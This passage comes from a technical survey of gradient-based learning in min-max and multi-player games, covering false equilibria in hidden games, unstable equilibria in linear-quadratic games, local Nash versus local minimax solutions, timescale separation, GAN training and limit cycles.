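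With one parameter per player, GDA and extragradient with small enough steps cannot cross these barriers either. Under both methods, a player at a peak of f stays there whatever the opponent does, and small steps preserve the order of points on a line, so a player who starts on one side of a peak cannot reach the other. With several parameters, finite steps drift slightly off the curve. Real networks also use the same weights for many outputs, so θ follows a changing mixture of several gradients and can leave any single path. For games with more than two actions, Flokas and colleagues avoid this sharing by giving each output its own parameters.

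### Safe starts circle the equilibrium

From a safe start, the following quantity stays constant under continuous-time GDA:

H = ∫ₚᶠ (z − p)/‖∇f‖² dz + ∫_qᵍ (z − q)/‖∇g‖² dz.

The integrals run from p to the current f and from q to the current g, and each slope is taken at the point on the path where the output equals z. Under the equations of motion, the time derivative of H is −v(f − p)(g − q) + v(f − p)(g − q) = 0, so H stays constant during play. Since H is zero at (p, q) and positive everywhere else, play that starts away from the equilibrium never reaches it.

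Flokas and colleagues proved that, with two actions per player, every safe start lies on a closed orbit. If both slopes have length 1, H is half the squared distance from (p, q) and the orbits are circles, as in the game xy. Each trajectory stays on its own orbit and does not approach a neighbouring one, so these orbits are not limit cycles. The time averages of f and g do converge to p and q.

With more actions, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, the motion can be more complicated. Flokas and colleagues changed variables so that the flow preserves volume, and used the constant H to show that trajectories stay bounded. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that almost every trajectory in the new variables returns arbitrarily close to its start, infinitely often. If the outputs are sigmoid functions, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the same recurrence holds in the original parameters for almost all starts.

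GDA does worse with finite steps than in continuous time. For sigmoid outputs and safe starts, H never decreases from one step to the next. In a simulation with p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the orbits looked almost periodic, but H began to rise after relatively few iterations.

Switching to extragradient or OGDA can help here. With one parameter per player, the eigenvalues at the hidden equilibrium are purely imaginary, ±iv f′g′, as in the game xy, so both methods spiral inwards from nearby starting points if their steps are small.

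### A start that leads to (0.4, 0.1)

When v = 1 and p = q = 0.5, the payoff is (f − 0.5)(g − 0.5). This is a game of Matching Pennies in which the maximiser gains 0.25 if the players choose the same action and loses 0.25 if they choose different ones. At the equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 0.5 and the payoff is 0.

Suppose θ starts on a hill of f whose top is 0.4, and φ starts in a valley of g whose floor is 0.1. Elsewhere, f reaches 1 and g reaches at least 0.5, so parameters that solve the game exist. The signs of the two velocities determine what happens:

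- On this hill f is at most 0.4, so f − 0.5 is negative. The velocity of φ, (f − 0.5)∇g, points down the slope of g, and g falls towards 0.1.
- Once g is below 0.5, g − 0.5 is negative as well. The velocity of θ, −(g − 0.5)∇f, points up the slope of f, and f rises towards 0.4.

If g starts above 0.5, θ first moves downhill on f, then retraces its path once g drops below 0.5. In continuous time, the dynamics end at f = 0.4 and g = 0.1 from every starting point where gradient ascent on f leads to this local maximum and gradient descent on g leads to this local minimum.

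For example, suppose f = 0.4 − θ² near the hilltop and g = 0.1 + φ² near the valley floor. One GDA step with a = 0.1 from θ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5 raises f from 0.31 to about 0.315 and lowers g from 0.35 to about 0.331. After 100 steps, f equals 0.4 to six decimal places and g is below 0.105.

The payoff at (0.4, 0.1) is (−0.1)(−0.4) = 0.04. With φ fixed, moving θ changes the payoff to 0.04 + 0.4θ², which is worse for the minimiser. With θ fixed, moving φ changes it to 0.04 − 0.1φ², which is worse for the maximiser. The point is therefore a strict local Nash equilibrium, but not a global one, because the minimiser could switch to parameters with f = 1 and obtain 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. It would be global if f could never exceed 0.4 and g could never fall below 0.1, so GDA has in effect solved a smaller game that contains only the outputs it can reach from its starting point.

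The 2018 stability tests show that a strict local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game attracts GDA, extragradient and OGDA for small steps. Here the eigenvalues are −0.8 and −0.2. With a = 0.1, GDA multiplies errors in θ and φ by 0.92 and 0.98 per step, and extragradient by 0.926 and 0.980. A smooth mirror map, as in OMD, multiplies each player's gradient near the point by a positive-definite matrix, which changes how fast the iterates approach the point but does not make it repel them. So switching between these rules does not help. Averaging the iterates does not help either, because their average converges to the same limit.

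A bad starting point for just one player can prevent both from reaching the equilibrium. Suppose θ can produce every output from 0 to 1, but φ starts on a slope where g stays between 0.1 and 0.3. Because g is always below 0.5, f rises towards 1, which makes g rise to 0.3. The payoff settles at 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so this time the maximiser does worse than at the equilibrium.

Flokas and colleagues proved that some choices of f and g create false equilibria that attract a set of starts with positive measure, so a random start can have a positive probability of ending at one. For v > 0, their construction uses a local minimum of f with a value below p and a local minimum of g with a value above q. The result also holds for GDA with finite steps if the step size is small enough. It does not establish how large a share of starts these false equilibria attract in a typical GAN.

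The paper's simulation of a false equilibrium is less informative than its theorem, because the minimiser's function f cannot reach its equilibrium value from any starting point. The simulation uses p = 0.4, q = 0.2, f(x) = 0.8 + 0.2σ(x) and g(y) = σ(y). The equilibrium requires f = 0.4, but f exceeds 0.8 for all parameters. In the simulation, f falls towards 0.8, the closest it can get.

A follow-up paper, *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021), pointed out that payoffs at points where outputs are stuck can be arbitrarily far from the value of the hidden game. It also proved that safe starts lead to a true solution if the hidden game is strictly convex-concave. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) later gave conditions under which an alternating version of GDA reaches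 an approximate equilibrium with high probability for wide two-layer networks with suitable random starts.

### Linear-quadratic games, where the equilibrium repels

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, found a different failure in games where several players steer one system. A vector z describes the system's state, and each player i adds a control input uᵢ:

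z(t + 1) = A z(t) + Σ Bᵢ uᵢ(t).

Each player uses a linear policy, uᵢ = −Kᵢ z, and chooses the matrix Kᵢ to minimise its own expected cost, the sum over time of zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ. Qᵢ penalises deviations of the state z from zero, and Rᵢ penalises effort. The players' interests can differ without being directly opposed, so the game is general-sum. Policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, adjusts a policy by gradient descent on its expected cost. When every player uses it with exact gradients, the result is simultaneous gradient descent on the matrices Kᵢ.

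These games are not convex, because the set of joint policies that stabilise the system is not convex and the cost is infinite outside it. Even so, Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, if the random initial states vary in every direction, a stabilising joint policy is stationary exactly when it is a global Nash equilibrium. Once the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces a single-agent control problem, in which every stationary policy is known to be globally optimal. This holds for each player, so at a stationary joint policy no player can gain by switching to another linear policy, and traps like (0.4, 0.1) cannot occur.

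The equilibrium can still be unstable, as in the game with losses x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy. Mazumdar and colleagues considered equilibria that are strict saddles of the gradient dynamics, which attract the players' policies in some directions and repel them in others. They proved that players who choose random initial policies near such an equilibrium almost surely fail to converge to it, however close they start and however small their steps. The proof covers only starting points near the equilibrium because the avoidance theorem for smooth games does not apply directly when costs can be infinite.

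To find examples, they generated two-player games with a two-dimensional state and one control input per player, so each player had two parameters to learn. They used

B₁ = (1, 1), B₂ = (b, 1), Q₁ = diag(0.01, 1), Q₂ = diag(1, q), R₁ = 0.01, R₂ = r,

where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero, and q is now a cost parameter. For each setting of b, q and r, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1. They computed an equilibrium of each game with a separate algorithm and checked the eigenvalues there.

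Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids, the same range that Mazumdar and colleagues reported in 2018. The highest share, about 250 games in 1,000, occurred near r = 0.35 with b = 0 and q = 0.01. The share was at least 5% at every tested setting with b = 0, yet the search found no such games when b varied from −0.5 to 0.5 with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. These findings are hard to reconcile because the two sets of games overlap at b = 0. The frequencies are therefore a rough guide at best. They also describe one family of small random games and may not carry over to practical control problems.

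Mazumdar and colleagues then ran policy gradient on two of the games, with a step size of 0.05 and starting points within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In each game, play moved away from the equilibrium and approached a limit cycle, and different starting points led to the same cycle. A three-player game also produced a limit cycle. The time averages of the players' parameters did not converge to the equilibrium, so averaging does not recover the solution here, although it does in hidden bilinear games.

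Extragradient and OGDA would not make the equilibrium stable in either of these two games. In terms of V, which points downhill for each player, the eigenvalues at one equilibrium are −10.88, −2.02, 0.21 and 0.06. Because the two positive eigenvalues are real, both methods amplify errors in those directions at any step size. The other equilibrium has eigenvalues −9.76, −0.54 and 0.01 ± 0.08i. There, extragradient could in principle turn the slow outward rotation into an inward one, but only with a step size above 1, and the eigenvalue −9.76 makes it unstable above about 0.1. OGDA becomes unstable above about 0.07.

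This failure cannot occur in zero-sum games, because there a Nash equilibrium is never a strict saddle of the gradient dynamics. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proved that three projected nested-gradient methods converge to the equilibrium in zero-sum linear-quadratic games.

### A wrong point that attracts and a right point that repels

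The two failures look different during training. At (0.4, 0.1) the gradients vanish and the payoff stops changing, so training appears to have succeeded. Only a comparison with distant parameters reveals the better option at f = 1. In the linear-quadratic games, the players would be at a global equilibrium if their gradients vanished, but they keep moving and their payoffs keep oscillating, so the failure is visible.

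The two failures also have different remedies. In the hidden game, a method such as extragradient may be able to reach the solution from a new random start. In the linear-quadratic games, almost every new start near the unstable equilibrium fails in the same way, so the dynamics around the equilibrium have to change.

*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to each player's cost, equal to a weight ρ times a measure of how far the player's actions deviate from a fixed guide policy. The penalty adds curvature in each player's own parameters. If ρ is large enough for this curvature to outweigh the destabilising interaction between players, play that starts near the modified game's equilibrium converges to it. The guide must stabilise the system but need not be an equilibrium policy. In a numerical example with an inaccurate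 guide, ρ = 0.001 was enough to stop the cycling near the true equilibrium. Larger values increased stability but moved the final policies further towards the guide.

Other work replaces gradient steps altogether. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2024) found in numerical experiments that policy iteration converged faster than several policy gradient methods and depended less on the initial policies. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studied players who do not know that they have opponents. Each player fits a model of the system to its own observations and computes the best policy for that model. Because the fitted model includes the opponents' influence, this policy is a noisy best response to the others' previous policies. Chu and colleagues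 proved that the policies converge almost surely to the Nash equilibrium if the equilibrium meets a stability condition. In simulations where the equilibrium was not globally stable, the policies could keep oscillating.

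## 2019 to 2020: when a limit point counts as a solution

When the three methods are applied to f₁(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, the origin attracts all of them, although the minimiser could lower its loss there by moving while the maximiser stays fixed. Daskalakis and Panageas were looking for local Nash equilibria, so they counted the origin as a wrong limit. From 2019, researchers disagreed about that judgement, because in many applications the maximiser would move too.

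### Accepting only local Nash equilibria

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, regarded every non-Nash attractor as an artefact of gradient dynamics, since at least one player there could gain by a small move of its own. They traced the attraction to the interaction between the players, represented by the entries −C and C in the Jacobian J with rows (−A, −C) and (C, B). As in f₁, a strong interaction can make a point attracting even when a player's own curvature, A or B, has the wrong sign.

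Their remedy cancels the interaction near stationary points. In continuous time, and where J has an inverse, it is

dz/dt = ½[V(z) + JᵀJ⁻¹V(z)],

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. Near a stationary point V(z) ≈ Je, so the second term is approximately Jᵀe and the error e changes at the rate ½(J + Jᵀ)e. The entries −C and C cancel, which leaves a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues −A and B. Both are negative exactly when A > 0 and B < 0, the conditions for a strict local Nash equilibrium. Because they are real, play does not spiral near the equilibrium either. In f₁ the eigenvalues become 0.25 and −1, so the origin now repels the minimiser.

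Inverting J takes too much computation for a neural network, so the practical algorithm, local symplectic surgery, keeps an approximate solution in an auxiliary vector and updates it by gradient descent on a least-squares problem. It requires products of J with vectors but never the whole matrix.

Mazumdar and colleagues tested the idea on a two-variable game,

f(x, y) = e^(−0.01(x² + y²)) [(0.3x² + y)² + (0.5y² + x)²].

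Simultaneous gradient descent has four attractors in this game, three of them local Nash equilibria, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Local symplectic surgery reached only the three equilibria, even from a starting point that led gradient descent to the fourth attractor. A second test trained a small GAN on eight clusters of points spaced around a circle. After 20,000 iterations, local symplectic surgery had learned the distribution, while gradient descent from the same initial weights had led to mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the data. This result from a small GAN is weak evidence about larger ones.

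The guarantee is also local. The algorithm can still end in a limit cycle, and it may diverge if the game has no local Nash equilibrium. Non-Nash attractors become saddle points of the new dynamics, which can slow the algorithm before it escapes. In *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Gupta, Liu and colleagues proved that another method based on second derivatives converges only to local Nash equilibria, and extended it to games with convex constraints.

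### Letting the minimiser move first

Jin and colleagues objected to the target itself. A Nash equilibrium is a solution for players who choose simultaneously, but adversarial training and GANs are sequential in their standard formulations. An engineer picks a classifier, and the attacker then chooses noise to defeat that classifier. Similarly, a good generator is one that does well against the best discriminator for that generator. The minimiser should therefore judge x by the worst case,

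φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

A global minimax point is a pair (x*, y*) in which x* minimises φ and y* maximises f(x*, y). Unlike a Nash equilibrium, it always exists if f is continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded.

The order of play can change a game's value. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* gives the example f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy. If the minimiser moves first, it must choose x = 0, because otherwise the maximiser could make xy arbitrarily large. The value is then 0. If the maximiser moves first, its best choice is y = 0, the minimiser responds with x = 1 or x = −1, and the value is −1/4. Since the two values differ, the game has no global Nash equilibrium.

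Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues defined a local version. A point (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a number δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every δ between 0 and δ₀ and every x and y within distance δ of x* and y*,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ with ‖y′ − y*‖ ≤ h(δ) of f(x, y′).

The left inequality makes y* a local maximum for the maximiser, who moves second. The right one means that the minimiser cannot gain by a small move once the maximiser has made its best nearby reply. That reply may need to be larger than the minimiser's move, so it has its own radius, h(δ), which must shrink to zero as δ does. At a local Nash equilibrium the right inequality holds with y′ = y*, so every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point.

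The game sin(x + y) has no Nash equilibrium of any kind, but it has local minimax points, which are the points where the sine equals 1. If the minimiser shifts x slightly, the maximiser restores the value 1 by shifting y by the same amount in the opposite direction.

For smooth games there is a test with second derivatives. With one variable per player, f differs from its value at a stationary point by approximately ½Au² + Cuv + ½Bv², where u and v are small changes in x and y. If B < 0, the maximiser's best reply to u is v = −Cu/B, and substituting it leaves ½(A − C²/B)u². The point is therefore a strict local minimax point if

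B < 0 and A − C²/B > 0.

With several variables per player, the matrix f_yy of second derivatives in y must be negative definite, and the matrix

f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx,

known as the Schur complement, must be positive definite. A strict local Nash equilibrium requires f_xx itself to be positive definite. The sequential test is weaker because the term subtracted from f_xx is never positive when f_yy is negative definite: the maximiser's reply can only make the minimiser's move less attractive.

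### The 2018 examples under different targets

In f₁, A = −0.25, B = −1 and C = 0.6, so A − C²/B = 0.11 and the origin passes the test. The maximiser's best reply to x is y = 0.6x, so φ(x) = 0.055x². The origin is the global solution of the sequential game, although it is not a local Nash equilibrium. Moving to x = 2 lowers the loss if y stays at 0, but raises it to 0.22 once the maximiser replies with y = 1.2.

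In f₂(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, B = 1, so the origin is not a solution under either concept. The worst-case loss φ is infinite everywhere because the maximiser can raise y²/2 + 4xy without limit. The origin is a solution if the maximiser moves first. The minimiser then answers y with x = −4y, which leaves −7.5y², and the maximiser's best choice is y = 0. But this order of moves is wrong for a problem where the minimiser is a generator or a classifier that moves first.

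These distinctions change how to interpret the 10,000-start experiment by Daskalakis and Panageas. Their polynomial has two non-Nash attractors, (1, 1), which behaves like the origin of f₁, and (0, 0), which behaves like the origin of f₂. The shares of runs that end at a wrong point are then as follows.

| What counts as a solution | GDA runs at a wrong point | OGDA runs at a wrong point |
|---|---|---|
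| Local Nash equilibrium | 19% | 54.8% |
| Local minimax point (minimiser first) | 0% | 25.8% |
| Local maximin point (maximiser first) | 19% | 29% |

OGDA does worse than GDA in every row, but how much worse depends on the target solution. A claim that a method converges to "spurious" points is therefore incomplete without a statement of which solution the method should have found.

### Giving the maximiser a larger step

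When both players use the same step size, GDA has no order of play. Timescale separation introduces one by giving the minimiser step size a and the maximiser step size τa, where τ > 1. If τ is very large, y almost reaches its best nearby reply before x has moved noticeably, so x approximately descends the worst-case loss.

The eigenvalues show the same effect. With one variable per player, the Jacobian now has rows (−A, −C) and (τC, τB). As τ grows, one eigenvalue approaches τB and the other approaches −(A − C²/B). Both are negative exactly when the point passes the strict local minimax test. For any number of variables and infinitesimally small steps, Jin and colleagues proved that in the limit τ → ∞ the stable points of GDA are the strict local minimax points and possibly some stationary points where f_yy is not invertible. They also showed that for any fixed τ, some game has a strict local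 minimax point that does not attract GDA, and some game has an attractor that is not a solution for either order of play.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved that every stationary point where f_yy and the Schur complement are invertible has a finite threshold τ* for the step-size ratio τ. With small enough steps, the point attracts GDA for every τ > τ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. They also proved that an attractor of ordinary GDA that is not a strict local minimax point becomes unstable above some finite ratio.

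With one variable per player, the thresholds follow from two conditions. A stationary point attracts GDA with small steps if τB < A and C² > AB. In f₁ this means τ > 0.25, which is why equal steps already work. One part of an example by Fiez and Ratliff is the game

f(x, y) = −x²/2 − xy − y²/4,

where A = −1, B = −½ and C = −1. The maximiser's best reply is y = −2x, which leaves x²/2, so the origin is the sequential solution. But GDA converges to it only if τ > 2. Extragradient has the same difficulty here. With equal steps its squared multiplier is 1 + 0.5a − 0.25a² + 0.25a³ + 0.25a⁴, which exceeds 1 at every step size a, so looking ahead cannot replace the separation.

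A larger step-size ratio τ can also stop GDA from converging to a stationary point that is not an equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff built a polynomial game with two variables per player, two strict local Nash equilibria and a third stationary point that is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point. All their runs started from the same point with a minimiser step size of 0.0005. GDA converged to the third point at τ = 0.75 and circled it at τ = 2. At τ = 5 and τ = 12, it converged to a local Nash equilibrium.

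These thresholds apply to GDA with small steps, and the look-ahead correction can raise them. For f₂, GDA moves away from the origin at every ratio τ above 1. Extragradient with a = 0.05 converges to the origin at τ = 2, where the multiplier has modulus 0.993, but moves away at τ = 3, where the modulus is 1.011.

The ratio is hard to choose in practice because τ* depends on second derivatives at a point that the players have not yet found. A very large ratio is safe for stability but slows convergence, because GDA requires aτ|B| < 2 to keep the maximiser stable. Doubling τ therefore halves the largest usable a, and x then approaches the solution about half as fast per step. The theorem also does not give the size of the basin of attraction, which could be tiny, or rule out limit cycles elsewhere.

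### When local and global minimax points differ

The local test identified the global solution in f₁, which is a quadratic game. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* proves that, in unconstrained quadratic games, a point is a local minimax point exactly when it is stationary and a global minimax point. Other games can have either kind of minimax point without the other.

A global minimax point need not be stationary. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with y restricted to values between −2π and 2π. At x = 0 the maximiser has two best replies, y = π and y = −π, both with value 1. If x becomes positive, the maximiser prefers the reply near π, and if x becomes negative, the one near −π. The value rises in both cases, so x = 0 is the minimiser's best choice. Yet at (0, π) the slope of f in x is 0.2π, or about 0.63. A gradient method moves x down that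 slope because it uses only the slope at the current point and does not account for the reply at −π. The only stationary point is (0, 0), where the maximiser is at a local minimum of its payoff, so this game has a global solution but no local minimax point.

Even a stationary global minimax point can fail the local definition. In the game f(x, y) = x³y, another example from *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, (0, 1) is such a point. If the minimiser moves to a slightly negative x, the loss becomes negative for every y near 1, so the move helps the minimiser locally. It doesn't help globally, because the maximiser can make the loss positive by choosing a large negative y.

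Conversely, a local minimax point may be far from a global solution. The false equilibrium at outputs (0.4, 0.1) in the hidden game of Matching Pennies is a strict local Nash equilibrium and therefore a strict local minimax point. By the theorem of Fiez and Ratliff, no timescale ratio makes this point repelling. Changing the target from local Nash to local minimax reclassifies points like the origin of f₁, but it does not help players who have converged to a false equilibrium.

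### Where trained GANs stop

Whether local Nash equilibria are a sensible target for GANs depends partly on whether the generator can reproduce the data exactly. If it can, there is a global Nash equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every input the same score. Mazumdar and colleagues relied on results of this kind when they took a local Nash equilibrium as the goal of GAN training. But the equilibrium is not strict. Fiez and Ratliff showed that, under common assumptions about GANs, the generator's curvature is zero there, because the discriminator is flat around the data and gives the same scores after small changes to the generator. They also proved that, with a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, the same point is a strict local minimax point and attracts GDA at every timescale ratio.

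A GAN may have no Nash equilibrium if its generator cannot reproduce the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved this in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) for several standard GANs whose data is normally distributed with standard deviation σ > 1. The linear generator turns standard normal noise z into Wz + u, but a constraint on W prevents it from stretching the noise in any direction.

In the one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN, as in f₁, the best generator could lower its loss against a fixed discriminator but not against one that adapts. The discriminator gives each number a score, with slope at most 1, and maximises the average score of real data minus that of generated data. Let σ = 2. The generator that comes closest to the data leaves the noise unchanged, and the best discriminator against it is D(x) = |x|, since real data lie farther from zero on average. The generator's loss is then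 0.80. If the generator shifts all its output by 1 while the discriminator stays fixed, the loss falls to 0.43, because the shifted output lies farther from zero on average. Once the discriminator adapts, the loss rises to 1.17.

The theorem does not cover every limited generator. If σ < 1 and the generator cannot shrink the noise, the best generator is part of a Nash equilibrium in the Wasserstein versions.

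Farnia and Ozdaglar then trained three kinds of GAN on two image sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the celebrity faces of CelebA, for 200,000 generator iterations. Next they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000 steps. The generator's loss could not have fallen if the networks had been at a local Nash equilibrium. In all six experiments it fell quickly, and the generated images deteriorated completely. So none of the six had reached a local Nash equilibrium, although the loss would also have fallen if training had not converged.

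A second test let the discriminator reply, with a penalty for moving far from its trained state. The original GAN objective then changed only slightly and the images kept their quality, which fits the sequential interpretation better. Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained GANs with this penalised reply. On CIFAR-10, the Inception score, a measure of image quality, rose from 4.16 to 4.56 in one setting and from 2.52 to 4.23 in another. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the new method used 20 discriminator steps per generator step instead of 5.

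In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) measured the gradients and curvatures of two types of GAN trained on a mixture of two normal distributions, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used extragradient for the mixture, and for the images they reported results for ExtraAdam, which combines extragradient with Adam. At the end of training the gradients were small, and in most cases the eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian indicated a stable point. Many eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, so the training dynamics rotate near these points, as they do in the simple examples.

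Berard and colleagues then computed the largest eigenvalues of each network's own matrix of second derivatives. The generator was always at a saddle point of its loss, not a local minimum, so it could have improved against a fixed discriminator, yet its samples scored well. They concluded that a GAN may not need to reach a Nash equilibrium to perform well.

This evidence counts against the local Nash target more clearly than it supports the local minimax one. The measurements cover each player's own curvature, but the sequential test for a local minimax point requires the Schur complement. In one CIFAR-10 experiment the discriminator was also at a saddle point, which would rule out a local minimax point in a zero-sum game. But the generator in that GAN had a separate loss, so the game was not zero-sum and the test does not apply directly. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss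 Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) suggests that the real goal for a GAN might be parameters that produce realistic images, a goal that is harder to define formally than any of these equilibria.

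## From 2020: cycles, impossibility theorems and computational hardness

Local Nash and local minimax points are both stationary points, so the choice between them matters only if the algorithm reaches a stationary point. Work from 2020 onwards showed that GDA, EG and OGDA may not reach one, because all three can converge to the same cycle. It also showed that some games have no satisfactory outcome for any sensible method, and that in the worst case, finding even an approximate stationary point takes exponentially many gradient evaluations.

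### One differential equation for all three methods

Hsieh and colleagues considered methods whose step sizes shrink towards zero and whose gradients may be noisy. Each method has the form

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + aₜ [V(zₜ) + wₜ],

where aₜ is the step size at step t and wₜ is the gap between V(zₜ) and the direction that the method uses. For GDA, this gap is only the noise in the gradients. For EG, it also contains the difference between the field at the trial point and the field at zₜ. If V changes by at most L times the distance moved, this difference is at most aₜL‖V(zₜ)‖ without noise, so it vanishes as the steps shrink. OGDA's stored gradient creates a similar gap, which also vanishes.

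The steps must shrink fast enough to average out the noise but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Steps proportional to 1/t meet both conditions. Hsieh and colleagues proved that each method's path then eventually follows solutions of dz/dt = V(z) as closely as desired over any fixed length of time. This also holds if the players take turns, or if one player takes several steps for each step of the other.

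Therefore, if play starts near enough to an attractor of this equation and the steps are small enough, each method converges to that attractor with probability as close to 1 as desired. In a game, an attractor can be a closed orbit that contains no stationary point.

This is consistent with the game xy, where EG reaches the equilibrium and GDA does not, because in that game the equation has no attractor for the two methods to share. Its orbits are all circles and none of them attracts its neighbours, so the small correction that EG adds determines the outcome. Hsieh and colleagues pointed out that such orbits are exceptional, because an arbitrarily small change to the game can destroy them.

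### A cycle in an almost bilinear game

Their main example adds a small term to the bilinear game:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε > 0.

The field is V(x, y) = (−y, x + ε(y − y³)), which is zero only at the origin. The maximiser is at a local minimum of its payoff there, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. Along the differential equation, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

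d(x² + y²)/dt = 2ε(y² − y⁴),

because the terms −xy and +xy cancel. When ε is small, play follows an almost perfect circle during each turn, so the average of this rate over a circle shows whether play drifts inwards or outwards. On a circle with squared radius s, the average of y² is s/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3s²/8. The average drift is therefore

εs(1 − ¾s).

Play drifts outwards when the squared radius s is below 4/3 and inwards when s is above 4/3, so for small ε there is an attracting cycle close to the circle s = 4/3. The gradients are not zero anywhere on this cycle. When Hsieh and colleagues simulated extragradient with ε = 0.01, it ended on the cycle.

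The game has no Nash equilibrium. If the minimiser moves first, its best choice is x = 0, and the maximiser replies with y = 1 or y = −1, which gives the value ε/4. But the slope of f in x is 1 or −1 at both points, so they are not stationary and gradient play cannot stop there.

The theorems of Hsieh and colleagues do not cover constant steps, but a short calculation shows how EG behaves with a constant step a. At the origin the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are approximately ε/2 ± i. One EG step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the origin, on average over a turn, by about

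1 + aε − a².

If a is smaller than ε, play leaves the origin. If a is larger than ε, play converges to it from nearby, although the maximiser is at the worst point in its neighbourhood. The same calculation at squared distance s gives the factor 1 + aε(1 − ¾s) − a², which equals 1 at

s = (4/3)(1 − a/ε).

The cycle therefore shrinks as the step size a grows, reaching the origin at a = ε. For ε = 0.1, its squared radius is about 1.2 at a = 0.01 and 0.67 at a = 0.05, and there is no cycle at a = 0.2. OGDA behaves almost identically. For GDA, the a² term has the opposite sign, so the cycle grows with the step size. Hsieh and colleagues tested constant steps with ε = 0.1 and a = 0.01, where the formula predicts a cycle, and both GDA and EG stayed near it.

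A larger step thus replaces cycling with convergence to a stationary point that is not an equilibrium.

A shrinking step eventually falls below ε, after which the origin repels play again, though play may move away very slowly. With ε = 0.01 and steps of 1/t, the number of steps must grow by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, for the squared distance from the origin to double. Steps that shrink more slowly reduce this delay, but a theorem about the eventual limit may still be of little use for predicting a training run of realistic length.

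### A stable point behind an unstable cycle

In a second example, which Hsieh and colleagues called a "forsaken" solution, a stationary point attracts nearby play but most starting points cannot reach it. The game is

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

Its only stationary point is near (0.08, 0.41). The eigenvalues there are about −0.04 ± 0.91i, so the point attracts all three methods when the steps are small.

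Farther out, the field points outwards everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 1.2 and inwards everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 4, so a path that enters the ring between them can never leave. The ring contains no stationary point, and by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path in the plane that stays in such a region must approach a closed orbit. Inside the smaller circle, an unstable cycle separates the starting points that lead to the stationary point from those that lead outwards. In simulations, EG runs that started outside the unstable cycle ended on the outer cycle. Noise can push a run across the unstable cycle even if it starts inside.

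Hsieh and colleagues described the shielded point, (0.08, 0.41), as the desirable solution. But f curves upwards in y there, with a second derivative of about 0.37, so the maximiser is at a local minimum of its payoff. The point is a local solution only if the maximiser moves first.

An unstable cycle can also shield a true equilibrium, as this variation on the almost bilinear game shows:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(−y²/2 + y⁴ − 8y⁶/15).

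At y = 0 the minimiser cannot change the payoff, which is zero for every x. At x = 0 the maximiser can only lower its payoff by moving, because the expression in brackets is negative for every y except zero. The origin is therefore a global Nash equilibrium, and it is the only stationary point. Averaging over a circle as before gives the drift

−2εs(s − ½)(s − 1).

For small ε, play reaches the equilibrium only if it starts at a squared distance below about ½. From farther away, it approaches a cycle with a squared radius of about 1. A larger step helps EG in this game because once a exceeds about ε/8, EG's inward pull is stronger than the outward drift at every distance, and both cycles disappear.

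### Adam, second-order methods and averaging

Hsieh and colleagues also tried Adam and ExtraAdam, which their theorems do not cover. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, rescales each coordinate of the gradient by its recent size. With default settings, both methods reduced the cycling in the almost bilinear game but converged to the origin. In the forsaken game, neither reached the shielded point.

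Three methods that use second derivatives did little better. Symplectic gradient adjustment corrects the step for the rotation of the field, competitive gradient descent lets each player anticipate the other's reply, and consensus optimisation adds a penalty on the length of the gradients. In the forsaken game, all three approached cycles like those of the simpler methods. In the almost bilinear game, only consensus optimisation escaped the cycle, and it converged to the origin. A penalty on gradient length pulls the players towards every stationary point, including those where the minimising player is at a local maximum or the maximising player is at a local minimum.

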